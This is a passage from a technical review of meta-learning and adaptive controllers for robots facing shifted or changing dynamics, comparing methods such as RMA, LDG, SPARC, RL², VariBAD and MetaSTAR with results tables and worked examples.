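The experiments compared DiAMetR with three standard meta-learning methods on four simulated tasks. Only one task changed the dynamics, by varying the wind as a point robot tried to reach a fixed target. The others moved the target. Wind speeds ranged from 0 to 0.05 in training and reached 0.09 in testing. DiAMetR matched or beat the other methods on all the test distributions, and its lead grew with the size of the shift. The other methods barely improved when they updated their weights on the same 250 trials. Choosing among DiAMetR's policies, each prepared for a different size of shift, generally worked better than always using the medium-shift policy. The policy for the largest shift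 did poorly when the real shift was small. In one walking task that rewarded progress continuously, the medium-shift policy did just as well as choosing. The results appear as graphs over four training runs.

The wind test favours the method because Ajay and colleagues assumed in their generative model that dynamics differ only by an added term, which is how wind acts on this robot. A change in motor gain doesn't fit this assumption, because it multiplies the effect of each command. Ajay and colleagues list more complex tasks with varying dynamics as future work.

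The method is also slow to choose a policy. In the wind task, it runs 250 trials of 25 steps, which take about two minutes at 50 commands a second, with a reset after every trial. It assumes that the shift is unknown but fixed during this time. If the wind rose halfway through the trials, the returns recorded in calm air would favour policies that no longer suited the conditions.

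## Experiments on controllers that estimate the dynamics from recent motion

SIRSA's results suggested that observations can help correct a false uncertainty set, but a simpler design omits the set. One network estimates the environment parameters from recent motion, another turns the estimate into commands, and neither changes its weights after training. In experiments, such controllers adapt well to changes within their training range and often work somewhat beyond it, but they perform poorly when a motor stops working.

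### A policy that receives the parameters

*Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) splits the controller into two networks. The first, a "universal policy", receives the state and the environment parameters and outputs the command. Training draws the parameters at random, as in domain randomisation, but because the policy receives them as input, it can learn a different way of moving for each value. The second network predicts the parameters from the current state and the last three states and actions. It is trained in simulation, where the true parameters are available, to minimise the squared error of its predictions.

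At first, the policy and estimator together performed much worse than the policy with the true parameters. The estimator had trained only on motion that the policy produced when given the correct parameters. A small error in the estimate makes the policy produce unfamiliar motion, which makes the next estimate worse. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the policy on the estimator's own predictions, recorded the resulting motion with the true parameters, added it to the training data, and trained the estimator again. After three to five rounds, the pair performed almost as well as the policy with the true parameters.

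In one test, the dynamics changed during the run as a simulated one-legged hopper crossed a track whose friction was 0.9 except on a ten-metre stretch. With the estimator, the hopper did about as well as one that received the true friction at every step, and sometimes better. A hopper that assumed 0.9 throughout did worse. The estimator had never trained on friction that changed within a run, but it used only the last three steps of motion, so three steps after a change it no longer relied on old data. Three steps were enough in a noiseless simulator with at most four unknown quantities.

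### Estimates that work better than the truth

In another test, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it. Training covered poles of 0.2 to 0.8 m with a weight of 0.1 to 1 kg at the tip, and testing extended to 1.4 m and 1.9 kg. Outside the training range, the controller with the estimator clearly outperformed the policy that received the true values.

A likely reason is that the policy was never trained on a pole length of 1.2 m, so its response to that input could be almost anything. The estimator learned to output values within the training range, so it tends to give the policy an input it can use. Similarly, the simple cart's estimate, confined to the training range, was wrong but usable when the true motor gain was 2.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimator also varies its output from moment to moment, which switches the policy between behaviours it already has, but they leave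 the question to further study.

### Searching for parameters that work

An estimate can be wrong when the motion is unfamiliar, and even a correct one may lead to actions that don't suit the new system. For these reasons, *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2018) keeps the universal policy but drops the estimator. Its method, SO-CMA, draws several parameter inputs from a Gaussian distribution and runs the policy on the target system with each. It then shifts the distribution towards the inputs with the highest returns and repeats the process. The final input doesn't have to be close to the system's true parameters.

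Searching by return could help the cart with a one-step delay. The delay made the estimate of the motor gain too low, which caused the swings to grow. A search by return over the same motor gains, from 0.5 to 1.5, would settle on b = 1.5. That value is wrong, but it gives a controller gain of 0.667, which makes the swings shrink by about 18 per cent a step.

The main experiment trained a hopper in one physics simulator and tested it in another that computes contacts differently. No method transferred when training varied only two parameters. With five parameters varied, SO-CMA transferred well, but a policy without memory, a policy with a ten-step history and the 2017 estimator all failed, even after further training on as much data from the target simulator as SO-CMA used. Results with ten parameters were similar.

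However, the search took 30,000 steps in a related test with altered ankle limits, or ten minutes at 50 commands a second. A real robot would fall while trying bad candidates. The dynamics also have to stay the same during and after the search.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) brought the two-network design to a physical four-legged robot with Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA). RMA estimates a compressed code instead of the parameters themselves, and trains in two phases.

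1. In the first phase, an encoder network receives 17 numbers from the simulator: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the local height of the ground. It compresses them into a code of eight numbers. The policy receives this code, the robot's state and its own previous action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the code keeps whatever helps the policy to act.
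2. In the second phase, an adaptation module learns to predict the code from the last 50 states and actions, which span half a second. The encoder's output serves as the correct answer. From the start, the policy runs on the module's own predictions, so the training data include plenty of stumbling.

The robot needs only the policy and the module. The module updates the code 10 times a second, and the policy sends commands 100 times a second using the latest code.

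A code can avoid some of the problems that non-identifiable parameters cause, which also limited SIRSA. Suppose the cart's motor gain is the product of motor strength and wheel grip. Half the carts have strength 0.5 and grip 2, and the rest have strength 2 and grip 0.5. The gain is 1 in both cases, so all the carts move identically. An estimator that minimises squared error predicts 1.25 for both strength and grip. Their product is 1.56, so the controller uses a gain of 1/1.56 = 0.64, and 36 per cent of the distance remains after each step. A code that held only the product would be 1 for every cart, and the cart would reach its target in one step.

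In the simulated tests, the parameters changed at random about once a second, more than twice as often as in training. The results cover three trained policies with 1,000 episodes each.

| Controller | Success | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (true code) | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 |
| Domain randomisation, no estimate | 62.4% | 1.13 |
| Estimate of the parameters themselves | 56.5% | 1.17 |
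| RMA without the adaptation module | 52.1% | 1.15 |
| Code tuned on test data | 41.7% | 0.95 |

RMA came close to the oracle. Estimating the 17 parameters directly led to fewer successes than making no estimate, which supports estimating a code instead. Tuning the code on test data took 40,000 steps, which is far too slow when the dynamics change every second. The test ranges went only slightly beyond the training ranges, with payloads up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg and motor strength up to 1.22 instead of 1.10. The table is therefore good evidence about frequent changes within the training prior, but weak evidence about what happens under a wrong prior.

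The robot trials went further outside the training conditions. A 12 kg Unitree A1 carried payloads of up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest in training, with a high success rate. Without the adaptation module it stopped making progress above 8 kg, though it rarely fell. With the module, it crossed a foam mattress in every trial and completed a 15 cm step down in 80 per cent of trials. Outdoors it never failed on sand, mud or tall grass, and it succeeded in 70 per cent of trials on hiking-trail stairs and 80 per cent on piles of cement and pebbles. Training had included neither stairs nor ground that gives way.

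Kumar and colleagues also recorded the code while conditions changed. When the robot stepped onto an oily sheet with plastic over its feet, it began to slip and parts of the code shifted. The gait soon regained roughly its old rhythm, with higher torque at the knee, and the code stayed at its new level. The robot crossed the patch in 90 per cent of runs. A 5 kg sandbag thrown onto its back produced a similar jump in the code, and the robot then recovered its height.

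The indoor comparisons used only five trials each, or two when a method failed badly. The researchers compared RMA with the manufacturer's controller and with RMA minus its adaptation module. They left out the controller trained with plain domain randomisation to protect the hardware, although it had done better in simulation than RMA without the module. The trials show that RMA worked on this robot and that its policy depended on the module, but they don't measure how much RMA gained over a policy trained to work without an estimate of the dynamics.

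### Learning a code without parameter values

In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to RMA's use of parameter labels. First, RMA's code covers only the parameters that the trainer chose to vary, but real robots also face changes that the trainer didn't include. Second, different parameters can have the same effect. For example, a heavier load and higher friction can both slow a robot's acceleration. RMA's first phase doesn't require such cases to have similar codes, so the module may have to predict very different codes from almost identical motion.

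In the Latent Dynamics Geometries (LDG) method, an encoder maps the last 50 states and actions to a code of three to five numbers, which the policy receives along with the current state. No network receives the parameter values. Training shapes the code with three objectives at once: raising the policy's return, helping another network predict the next state, and lowering a contrastive loss.

The contrastive loss compares short windows of motion. Windows i and j come from simulators with the same parameters, and z is the code of a window. The loss for this pair is

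−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/λ) / Σ over k ≠ i of exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/λ) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two codes, λ is a constant (1 in the experiments) and the sum runs over all other windows in the batch. The loss falls when matching windows have similar codes and when the remaining windows have different ones. Suppose a batch holds one matching window and two others. If all the codes point the same way, the loss is 1.10. If the two others are at right angles to the pair, it is 0.55. Giving every window the same code is therefore a poor solution.

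Computing this loss requires knowing which windows share the same parameters, but not the parameters' values. LDG therefore still relies on a simulator and on someone's choice of which parameters to vary. It can generalise somewhat to parameters that were not varied in training. An encoder trained with varying mass and fixed damping still arranged unfamiliar damping values in order, presumably because mass and damping both resist motion. This generalisation failed when the unfamiliar parameter had a much stronger effect than anything varied in training.

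### What the regret bound assumes

Xu and colleagues motivate the loss with a bound on regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the test system. It rests on several assumptions:

- In every state and for every action, the next-state distributions of the training and test systems differ by at most ε in total variation.
- At every moment, the distributions of states that the controller visits in the two systems differ by at most C, which is below 1.
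- The trained policy falls short of the best policy for the training system by at most e.
- The policy's action probabilities change by at most L times the change in the code.
- Windows from one system have codes within δ of their average, and the average code moves by at most K times the total variation distance between two distributions of windows.

The constant K, the encoder's Lipschitz constant, measures how strongly the code reacts to a change in motion. With rewards of at most R and a discount factor γ,

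regret ≤ 2γRε/(1 − γ)² + e + 2R · Σ γ^t [ C + 2Lδ + L·K·D(t) ]

where D(t) limits how far apart the two systems' recent motion can be. Different motion changes the code, the new code changes the actions, and the actions change the motion again. With a history of H steps, the limit on D(t) settles only if L·K·H is below 1. The bound gets smaller as δ and K get smaller, and the contrastive loss is meant to reduce both.

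The bound is uninformative for these robots. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and R, its first term alone exceeds the largest possible return once ε passes about 0.005. In a noiseless simulator, any difference in the next state makes ε equal to 1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on D(t) is loose and use it to guide the design. It is an incomplete guide, because an encoder that gives every window the same code has K = 0 but gives the policy no information.

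Their experiments also suggest that a smooth encoder is not enough. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, a rough estimate of K was 20.8 without the contrastive loss, 7.8 with it, and 3.3 for an encoder smoothed by spectral normalisation. The smoothest encoder helped inside the training range, where it averaged 4384 against 2462 without the contrastive loss. With drifting parameters, these two scored almost the same (4661 and 4673), while LDG scored 5293. The researchers attribute LDG's advantage to the contrastive loss, which spreads unlike dynamics apart.

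### Results on four simulated bodies

The main experiments used four standard MuJoCo bodies: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. One test scaled the mass or damping. Another multiplied the parameters by a new factor between 0.9 and 1.1 every 200 steps. In the last test, one motor stopped working after 200 steps. The table gives average returns over five random seeds. The "no contrast" column is LDG without the contrastive loss.

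| Body and test | Plain randomisation | Oracle | RMA | No contrast | LDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, normal | 3011 | 2545 | 3102 | 2893 | 3434 |
| Hopper, mass × 2 | 809 | 2747 | 563 | 711 | 1349 |
| Hopper, rescaled | 2701 | 2192 | 3089 | 2628 | 3294 |
| Hopper, dead motor | 182 | 149 | 394 | 255 | 596 |
| Walker2d, normal | 4696 | 3389 | 4139 | 4749 | 5320 |
| Walker2d, damping × 2.2 | 4651 | 4237 | 4096 | 4708 | 5349 |
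| Walker2d, rescaled | 3351 | 3121 | 4062 | 4673 | 5293 |
| Walker2d, dead motor | 739 | 364 | 292 | 238 | 952 |
| HalfCheetah, normal | 5753 | 9589 | 9281 | 6466 | 8022 |
| HalfCheetah, mass × 2 | 3705 | 5676 | 5615 | 4566 | 5284 |
| HalfCheetah, rescaled | 5769 | 9407 | 9121 | 6399 | 7849 |
| HalfCheetah, dead motor | 1593 | 2913 | 2862 | 2291 | 2071 |
| Ant, normal | 3909 | 3182 | 1033 | 2062 | 4804 |
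| Ant, damping × 2.2 | 4228 | 3122 | 666 | 3602 | 4789 |
| Ant, rescaled | 2044 | 2290 | 623 | 3087 | 3462 |
| Ant, dead motor | 1533 | −7 | 72 | 729 | 1003 |

On Hopper at double mass, LDG scored more than twice as high as RMA but only half as high as the oracle. The oracle scored 2747 and RMA 563. Both run the same policy, so the gap comes entirely from RMA's wrong codes. At half mass, the wrong codes helped, and RMA scored 3092 while the oracle scored 625. It is unclear how unfamiliar double mass was, because the paper says in one place that mass was fixed during training and in another lists a training range of 0.5 to 2.

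The rescaling test is weaker evidence about changing dynamics than the Ant scores suggest. LDG scored 3462 on Ant and RMA 623, but RMA had scored only 1033 when the dynamics stayed fixed. It had averaged 4108 on five other settings inside the training range, so its performance on Ant was already erratic. On the other three bodies, rescaling lowered RMA's score by less than 2 per cent. Rescaling by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 is a mild change, and a policy that tolerates it barely needs to adapt.

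SO-CMA, which searches RMA's code space, took about 42,000 steps for each setting. Its score fell from 3260 under normal conditions to 420 with rescaling on Hopper, and from 5193 to 649 on Walker2d, as expected for a search that assumes fixed dynamics. On Ant, however, it scored 4787 with rescaling, more than any other method in the table.

RMA beat LDG on HalfCheetah in every test. Xu and colleagues suspect that the contrastive loss makes the code change too smoothly for a gait that depends on sudden, strong reactions. The table gives averages without error margins, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

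After a motor failure, Walker2d earned a return of 292 with RMA and 952 with LDG, down from about 4100 and 5300 under normal conditions. The lower scores count only reward earned after the failure, so this comparison overstates the drop. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, an undamaged robot would earn about four-fifths of its normal return over the same period. Relative to that return, RMA kept about 9 per cent of its performance and LDG about 22 per cent. The highest share kept by any method in the table is about half, for plain randomisation on Ant.

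Plain randomisation also beat RMA on Walker2d after the failure. An estimate of the dynamics can be worse than none when a motor is dead, as it can with the delayed cart. LDG's lead on Hopper and Walker2d fits the researchers' explanation that a dead joint moves much like a very stiff and heavy one, which the encoder can represent. But when they added the contrastive loss to an older method that also infers a code from history, that method scored 2049 on Ant after the failure, twice LDG's score, and 1300 on Walker2d. With rescaling, it did much worse than LDG on both bodies.

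### How much history to use

Xu and colleagues also trained LDG with histories of different lengths.

| Steps of history | Walker2d, rescaled | Walker2d, dead motor | Ant, rescaled | Ant, dead motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4486 | 236 | 1688 | 868 |
| 30 | 4530 | 393 | 1355 | 1733 |
| 50 | 5293 | 952 | 3462 | 1003 |
| 70 | 5137 | 1489 | 2129 | 733 |

They conclude that 50 steps of history work best, because ten hold too little information and 70 dilute the latest evidence. This was true for both Walker2d and Ant when parameters were rescaled, but with a dead motor, Walker2d did best with 70 steps and Ant with 30. LocoFormer, which appears among the trials on physical robots, uses a far longer history.

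A longer window also takes longer to clear old data after a change, the trade-off that the theory of sliding windows describes. For 49 steps after a jump, a 50-step window holds motion from both the old and the new dynamics. If every training window came from a single set of parameters, the network was not trained on such mixtures. Xu and colleagues argue that RMA then predicts an average code, which may suit neither the old dynamics nor the new.

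Training an estimator on windows that contain a change in the dynamics can reduce the errors such windows cause. Kumar and colleagues redrew the parameters with a probability of 0.004 at each step of a training episode, so about 18 per cent of their 50-step windows contained a change. The training target was always the current code, so the module learned to favour recent evidence. In their tests, about 40 per cent of windows contained a change, and RMA still came within three percentage points of the oracle.

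### Training both networks at once

RMA's second phase needs a finished policy from the first, so someone has to choose which saved version to use. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) remove this step in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*. Their method, SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control), simultaneously trains an expert policy, which receives the true parameters, and a module that predicts the expert's code from history. A second policy uses the predicted code and regularly copies the expert's other weights. This second policy gathers the training experience, so the data reflect the module's errors. The module has to predict a code that keeps changing as the expert learns.

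The main tests used the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers scored about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, dimensions, weight distribution, drivetrain and similar features were. They trained on the most ordinary 80 per cent and tested on the rest. The table shows results on these unseen cars, averaged over three training runs. The first number is the lap time divided by the built-in driver's lap time, with 2.0 for a car that never finished a lap. The second is the share of cars that finished a lap.

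| Controller | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.064 / 95.2% | 1.175 / 81.9% | 0.956 / 100% |
| History, no code | 1.083 / 92.6% | 1.120 / 86.7% | 0.955 / 99.3% |
| RMA | 1.056 / 97.1% | 1.300 / 78.0% | 0.967 / 100% |
| SPARC | 1.049 / 98.1% | 1.120 / 89.0% | 0.963 / 100% |
| Oracle | 1.135 / 90.9% | 1.118 / 89.6% | 1.135 / 85.3% |

Leaving out the oracle, Grooten and colleagues count SPARC as fastest on two of the three tracks. Its lead over the plain-history policy on the Nürburgring is only 0.0005, far less than the standard error, and its lead over RMA on Grand Valley is also within the error. SPARC's stronger result is that it got more unseen cars round these two longer tracks. Both simpler policies were faster on the short Catalunya track, and the plain-history policy was faster than SPARC on all three tracks with cars seen in training.

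The oracle had the fastest laps on familiar cars, but on unseen cars it was the worst on two tracks. The 2017 results with long poles showed the same pattern. Giving a policy the true parameters helps if it has trained on similar values, but can harm its performance otherwise.

A more controlled test used one car and varied its engine power and mass, from 75 to 125 per cent of their normal values in training and from 50 to 150 per cent in testing. Over 320 out-of-range settings and three training runs, the reported success rates work out to one failure for SPARC, eight for RMA and twelve for the policy without history. RMA struggled mostly when the car was light and its engine powerful. Most of these settings were evidently easy, since even the policy without history completed nearly 99 per cent of them.

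In MuJoCo, the researchers varied the wind and tested on a range twice as wide as in training. On HalfCheetah, SPARC averaged 10,018 (standard error 476) outside the training range, and RMA averaged 9,034 (standard error 634). On Walker2d, SPARC (2,528) and the policy without history (2,496) effectively tied. On Hopper, SPARC scored 1,348, slightly below the policy with plain history (1,367) and well below the oracle (1,710).

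The last test used a game update that changed the physics after the controllers had been trained. The researchers ran the old controllers on the new version with the unseen cars. SPARC finished a lap with more than 95 per cent of the cars and slowed only slightly, while the other methods slowed much more. The oracle finished with about 90 per cent. Its inputs described the car but not the new physics, whereas SPARC's history reflected both. The researchers did not know exactly what the update had changed, so the test can't show how large a change in physics SPARC would tolerate.

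## Experiments on controllers with long memory

The estimators in the previous section learned to infer what a designer had specified, such as the friction or which stretches of motion came from the same simulator. A controller with a longer memory can learn from reward alone what to infer from its history. Such controllers adapt quickly to tasks like those in training, but their scores usually fall outside the training range. Where the scores don't fall, the nearest trained behaviour would often have scored about as well. Most of these tests change the robot's goal but not its dynamics.

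### How reward alone teaches a network to adapt

RL² is the earliest and simplest of these methods. As Hoppmann and Scholz describe it, the policy is a recurrent network that reads each new state, action and reward and updates a hidden state, which serves as its memory. During training, the network runs K episodes in a row on one task. The hidden state carries over between these episodes and resets only when a new task begins. After the K episodes, training updates the weights to increase the reward earned over all of them. After deployment, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes.

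Training the network on its total reward over all K episodes teaches it to explore. Suppose an episode is a single pull of one of two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives 1 on every pull in 40 per cent of tasks and nothing in the rest. With one episode, A is the better choice. With two, the best plan is to pull B first and switch to A if B gives nothing. This plan gives an average total of 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 1.1, against 1 for pulling A twice. Networks that test B and remember the result therefore score higher, so training favours this behaviour even though nobody programs it in.

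*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this as turning a hard inference problem into a regression problem. The trained memory works like the state machines in the earlier coin and bandit experiments, where networks came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour. With the levers, it only has to store whether B has produced a reward.

The levers also show how a wrong prior can stop such a controller from learning. If B gives a reward in only 5 per cent of training tasks, testing B lowers the expected total from 3 to about 2.7, even over six episodes, so a well-trained network never pulls it. If the network is deployed where B always gives a reward, it still doesn't pull B, and its history never contains the evidence that would correct it.

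### Adding a belief

VariBAD adds a prediction target. Its recurrent encoder reads the history and outputs a probability distribution over a code for the current task. A second network, the decoder, uses the code to predict states and rewards. The policy receives the current state and the whole distribution, so it can act differently when the code is uncertain. Training raises the reward, improves the predictions, and penalises abrupt changes in the distribution between steps. It does not require the true parameters. After deployment, all the weights stay fixed and only the distribution changes as the history grows.

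Hoppmann and Scholz report that VariBAD explored almost Bayes-optimally in a small grid world, falling short by at most 14 per cent on its worst task. However, nothing in its training makes its belief distribution widen when the dynamics are unlike any it was trained on, so the belief can be narrow and wrong, as it could be for SIRSA.

### In-context reinforcement learning

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) uses the broader term "in-context reinforcement learning" for adaptation by memory. The term means that a model with fixed weights infers the task from its history and acts better as a result. "Context" here means whatever the model reads, which may include demonstrations or retrieved records of older episodes, and not the environment parameters.

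Training objectives differ within this family. Algorithm distillation trains a network to imitate recorded runs of another learning algorithm, so that the network learns to improve gradually as that algorithm did. Other methods learn good actions from logged examples. A third group maximises reward directly, as RL² does, but often uses a transformer instead of a recurrent network. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) introduced one of these, TrMRL, which reads a queue of recent states, actions and rewards, weights each past step by its similarity to the current one, and drops the oldest step when the queue is full. On a simulated runner, it reached its best performance on a new task in about 20 steps.

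A transformer can also ignore its history and still do well on new tasks that resemble the old ones. Run and Ding therefore propose presenting the same state with different histories. For the cart at distance 1, a history collected with b = 0.5 should produce the command −2, and one collected with b = 2 should produce −0.5. The change in the command also has to improve the result on the cart that the history came from.

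### Goals that training omits or makes rare

*Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared three training distributions on a simple navigation task. An agent starts at the centre of a square and succeeds if it stops within 0.1 of a goal on a circle of radius 0.9. The test goals were spread evenly around the circle. The training goals were either spread evenly, confined to part of the circle, or spread over all of it but concentrated in one region.

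Training evenly across the goals gave the best results throughout. With partial training, the agent overfitted to the goals it had seen and failed to generalise to the others. With biased training, it struggled to adapt to goals in the thinly covered regions. Covering every goal was therefore not enough, because the grain-of-truth argument guarantees only eventual recovery from bad weights and the agent had only a few steps to adapt.

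Zhang and colleagues used MAML, which adapts by updating weights, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about memory. They report the results as training curves and diagrams, without a table of success rates. The lever example suggests that a memory-based agent would be vulnerable to the same problem, because it also learns where to look from the training distribution.

### Running faster than in training

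The 2022 TrMRL paper compared memory-based controllers on tasks outside their training range. Each controller had to make HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, run at a target speed that the controller could infer only from its reward. Training covered target speeds from 0 to 3, and the test used 20 targets between 3 and 4. The paper graphs the results as averages over three training runs.

Hoppmann and Scholz read approximate returns from that graph. TrMRL stayed at about −100, RL² at about −150, and VariBAD moved between −100 and −300 from one episode to the next. MAML did no better than −400. On targets inside the range, the three memory-based methods all scored around −25. PEARL, another method that infers a code for the task, did best on locomotion inside the range but poorly outside it, so the methods' ranking inside the range did not predict their ranking outside it.

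The TrMRL paper concludes that its transformer learned a robust way of adapting while the other methods memorised aspects of the training tasks. But TrMRL could also have earned its score by running at 3, the fastest trained speed. The reward at each step is minus the gap between actual and target speed, less a small penalty for effort. A robot that always ran at 3 would miss these targets by 0.5 on average. If an episode lasts 200 steps, as it does in a later version of this task, that robot would score −100 before the effort penalty, which is about what TrMRL scored. The test shows that TrMRL remained stable outside its training range and that VariBAD did not, but it does not show that TrMRL ever ran faster than it had in training.

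VariBAD did better than TrMRL on a task of pushing an object to an unknown place, where different goals can produce the same early experience. Its success rate varied between 0.5 and 0.8, while TrMRL's stayed at 0.5. An explicit belief seems to help when the history is ambiguous but the task is familiar.

### MetaSTAR

*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaSTAR, which learns entirely from logged data. A transformer reads states, actions and previous rewards and learns to predict a compressed form of what comes next. It also produces a code for the task, and a separate loss pulls codes from the same task together and pushes codes from different tasks apart. The policy trains on real and predicted transitions, with a penalty on actions that the logs do not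 support. After deployment, all weights stay fixed, and the robot takes random actions to fill its history, computes the task code and acts on it.

The table shows returns in the final episode of adaptation, averaged over three training runs. In the sparse tasks, the robot earns reward only when it is close to the target.

| Task | Training targets | Out-of-range targets | MetaSTAR, in range | MetaSTAR, out of range | Best other method, out of range |
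|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 45° to 315° | the remaining 90° | 269 | 59 | about 0 |
| HalfCheetah, speed | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 and 2.5 to 3 | −53 | −107 | −110 |
| HalfCheetah, speed, sparse | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 and 2.5 to 3 | 269 | 142 | 135 |
| Point robot, position, sparse | 22.5° to 157.5° | 22.5° at each end | 36 | 7 | 10 |

Outside the range, MetaSTAR clearly leads only on Ant. On the two speed tasks, its margin over the next method is smaller than the reported spread between runs, and on the point robot it does worse than some other methods.

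The speed results again match what the nearest trained behaviour would achieve. Running at 0.5 or 2.5, whichever is closer, would miss the new targets by 0.25 on average, which lowers the score by 50 over 200 steps. Subtracting that from the in-range score of −53 gives −103, close to MetaSTAR's −107. In the sparse version, the robot receives reward whenever it is within 0.5 of the target speed, so running at the nearest trained speed always earns some reward.

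On Ant, MetaSTAR kept only 22 per cent of its return when tested on running directions missing from training. These directions lie between trained ones, and none is more than 45° from the nearest. A robot running in the nearest trained direction would still make about 90 per cent as much progress along the target direction on average. The robot therefore already had usable gaits, and the fault is more likely in how the code or the policy handled an unfamiliar direction.

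A controller can also encounter unfamiliar histories on familiar tasks, because its own exploration differs from the behaviour in the logs. On Ant, UNICORN, one of the earlier methods in the comparison, averaged 210 when it inferred the task from logged data and 140 when it collected the data itself. MetaSTAR's average fell from 236 to 230. On the point robot, the same switch cut MetaSTAR's score from 42 to 21 and UNICORN's from 40 to 6. Yu and colleagues encountered a similar problem in 2017, when their estimator failed on motion caused by its own errors.

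### New goals and new dynamics

The out-of-range tests of TrMRL and MetaSTAR changed only the goal. Qian and colleagues varied mass and friction on a one-legged hopper, from about 0.3 to 3.4 times normal, but they did not hold out any part of that range for testing. MetaSTAR averaged 279 within the range and UNICORN averaged 289, a difference well within the spread between runs.

Good results on new goals are weak evidence about how a controller will handle new dynamics. A new target speed doesn't change the physics, so every trained gait still works and the robot has time to learn which behavior is rewarded. But if the robot's body becomes heavier, every command has a different effect, and the robot may fall before its history contains much evidence of the change.

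*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a task that makes the two easy to separate. A point moves on a plane according to

s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t) + w

where s is its position, a its action and w a hidden wind. Each component of the action is at most 0.1 in size, and each component of the wind at most 0.08, so the point can always make headway. One step is enough to calculate w, but finding the goal takes a search. Training samples 80 winds from the full range and 80 goals from three of the four quadrants of a circle. Because the agent has never earned reward in the fourth quadrant, a failure to search there says something about its prior over goals and nothing about its ability to cope with wind.

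*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) tests unfamiliar body masses on Hopper and Walker. It reports that the learned codes for these bodies are still ordered by mass. This is encouraging, but the ordering helps only if the policy responds well to the codes. The racing oracle, for example, did badly on unfamiliar cars even when given their exact parameters.

### Does training on change teach a network to forget?

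In the basic form of RL² and VariBAD, the task stays the same until the memory resets. Evidence in memory never becomes outdated during training, so training does not reward the network for discarding it. A network that must handle change probably needs to be trained on tasks that change before the memory resets.

In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, LSTMs and other recurrent networks to predict sequences whose source changed at hidden moments and stayed constant in between. The networks' predictions came close to those of known Bayes-optimal algorithms. Although they were trained only to predict the next symbol, the networks behaved as if they were inferring when the source had switched and what its new parameters were.

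Such a network learns a prior over how often change occurs, like the one the cart's controller assumed for jumps in its motor gain. Suppose a coin switches between landing heads 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the time, and has just produced a long run of heads. A perfect predictor trained with a 1 per cent chance of a switch at every flip gives a probability of at least 50 per cent that the coin has switched after two tails in a row. If the chance in training was 0.01 per cent, it takes five tails in a row to reach that probability.

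Control is harder than predicting coin flips because a controller's actions affect what it observes next. There is little evidence on how controllers behave when the rate of change differs between training and test. In simulation, the RMA robot coped with changes more than twice as frequent as in training, but it reads only half a second of history, so old observations soon drop out. The transformer that Chen and colleagues trained on bandits lost its lead when rewards cycled faster than in any training run. Neither experiment tested a robot controller with a long memory at a rate of change outside its training.

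### When old evidence becomes harmful

Run and Ding argue that changing dynamics alter the role of memory. While a task stays fixed, a longer history usually gives the controller more evidence about it. After a change, the controller has to work out which parts of its history still apply. It can't judge this by age alone, because the earlier dynamics may return.

They define the value of one item c in the history as

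E[ Q(with the whole history) − Q(with c removed) ]

where Q is the expected future reward under the present dynamics. An item with negative value is making the controller worse. Take the cart with a four-step window just after b jumps from 0.5 to 2.5, when its distance from the target has grown to 4. The window holds three old estimates and one new one, and the next step takes the cart to a distance of 6. Without one of the old estimates it would go to about 4.6, and without all three it would reach the target. If b later returned to 0.5, the old estimates would help again and the new one would do the harm.

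An average return may not show whether a controller recovers from a change in dynamics. Suppose the dynamics change at step 800 of a 1,000-step run, and the best possible reward is 1 per step both before and after. One controller earns 0.8 at every step, while another earns 1 until the change and 0 afterwards. Both average 0.8, but only the first still works after the change. Tests on new tasks can't detect this failure if each task stays fixed throughout.

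Run and Ding want evaluations to report several things besides the average:

- performance before a change, the drop immediately after it, and the time to recover
- dynamic regret
- how much outdated evidence in the history harms the controller
- how much retrieved memories help, and whether the controller reuses old evidence when earlier dynamics return
- how the results vary with the frequency of changes and with how easily the controller can observe them

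Dynamic regret adds little to average return here. When controllers face the same sequence of dynamics, their total dynamic regret is a constant minus their total reward, so it ranks them exactly as average return does. Both controllers in the example have a total regret of 200. A plot of regret over time would show how they differ, but recovery time shows it more directly.

Some experiments report parts of this. Wibowo and colleagues' score includes the speed of recovery, and Iten and colleagues tracked regret before and after the actuators weakened and compared keeping old data with deleting it. Both studied systems that keep learning after the change. For controllers with fixed weights, Xu and colleagues measured the reward earned after a motor failed, and Chen and colleagues measured dynamic regret on bandits. Run and Ding note that the field has no common standard for reporting these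 results.

These experiments also suggest that when a controller fails after the dynamics change, the cause may not be too small a network. The system may have given the network the wrong part of the history, or training may never have included outdated evidence. Adding parameters would not fix either problem.

### Scale and interpolation

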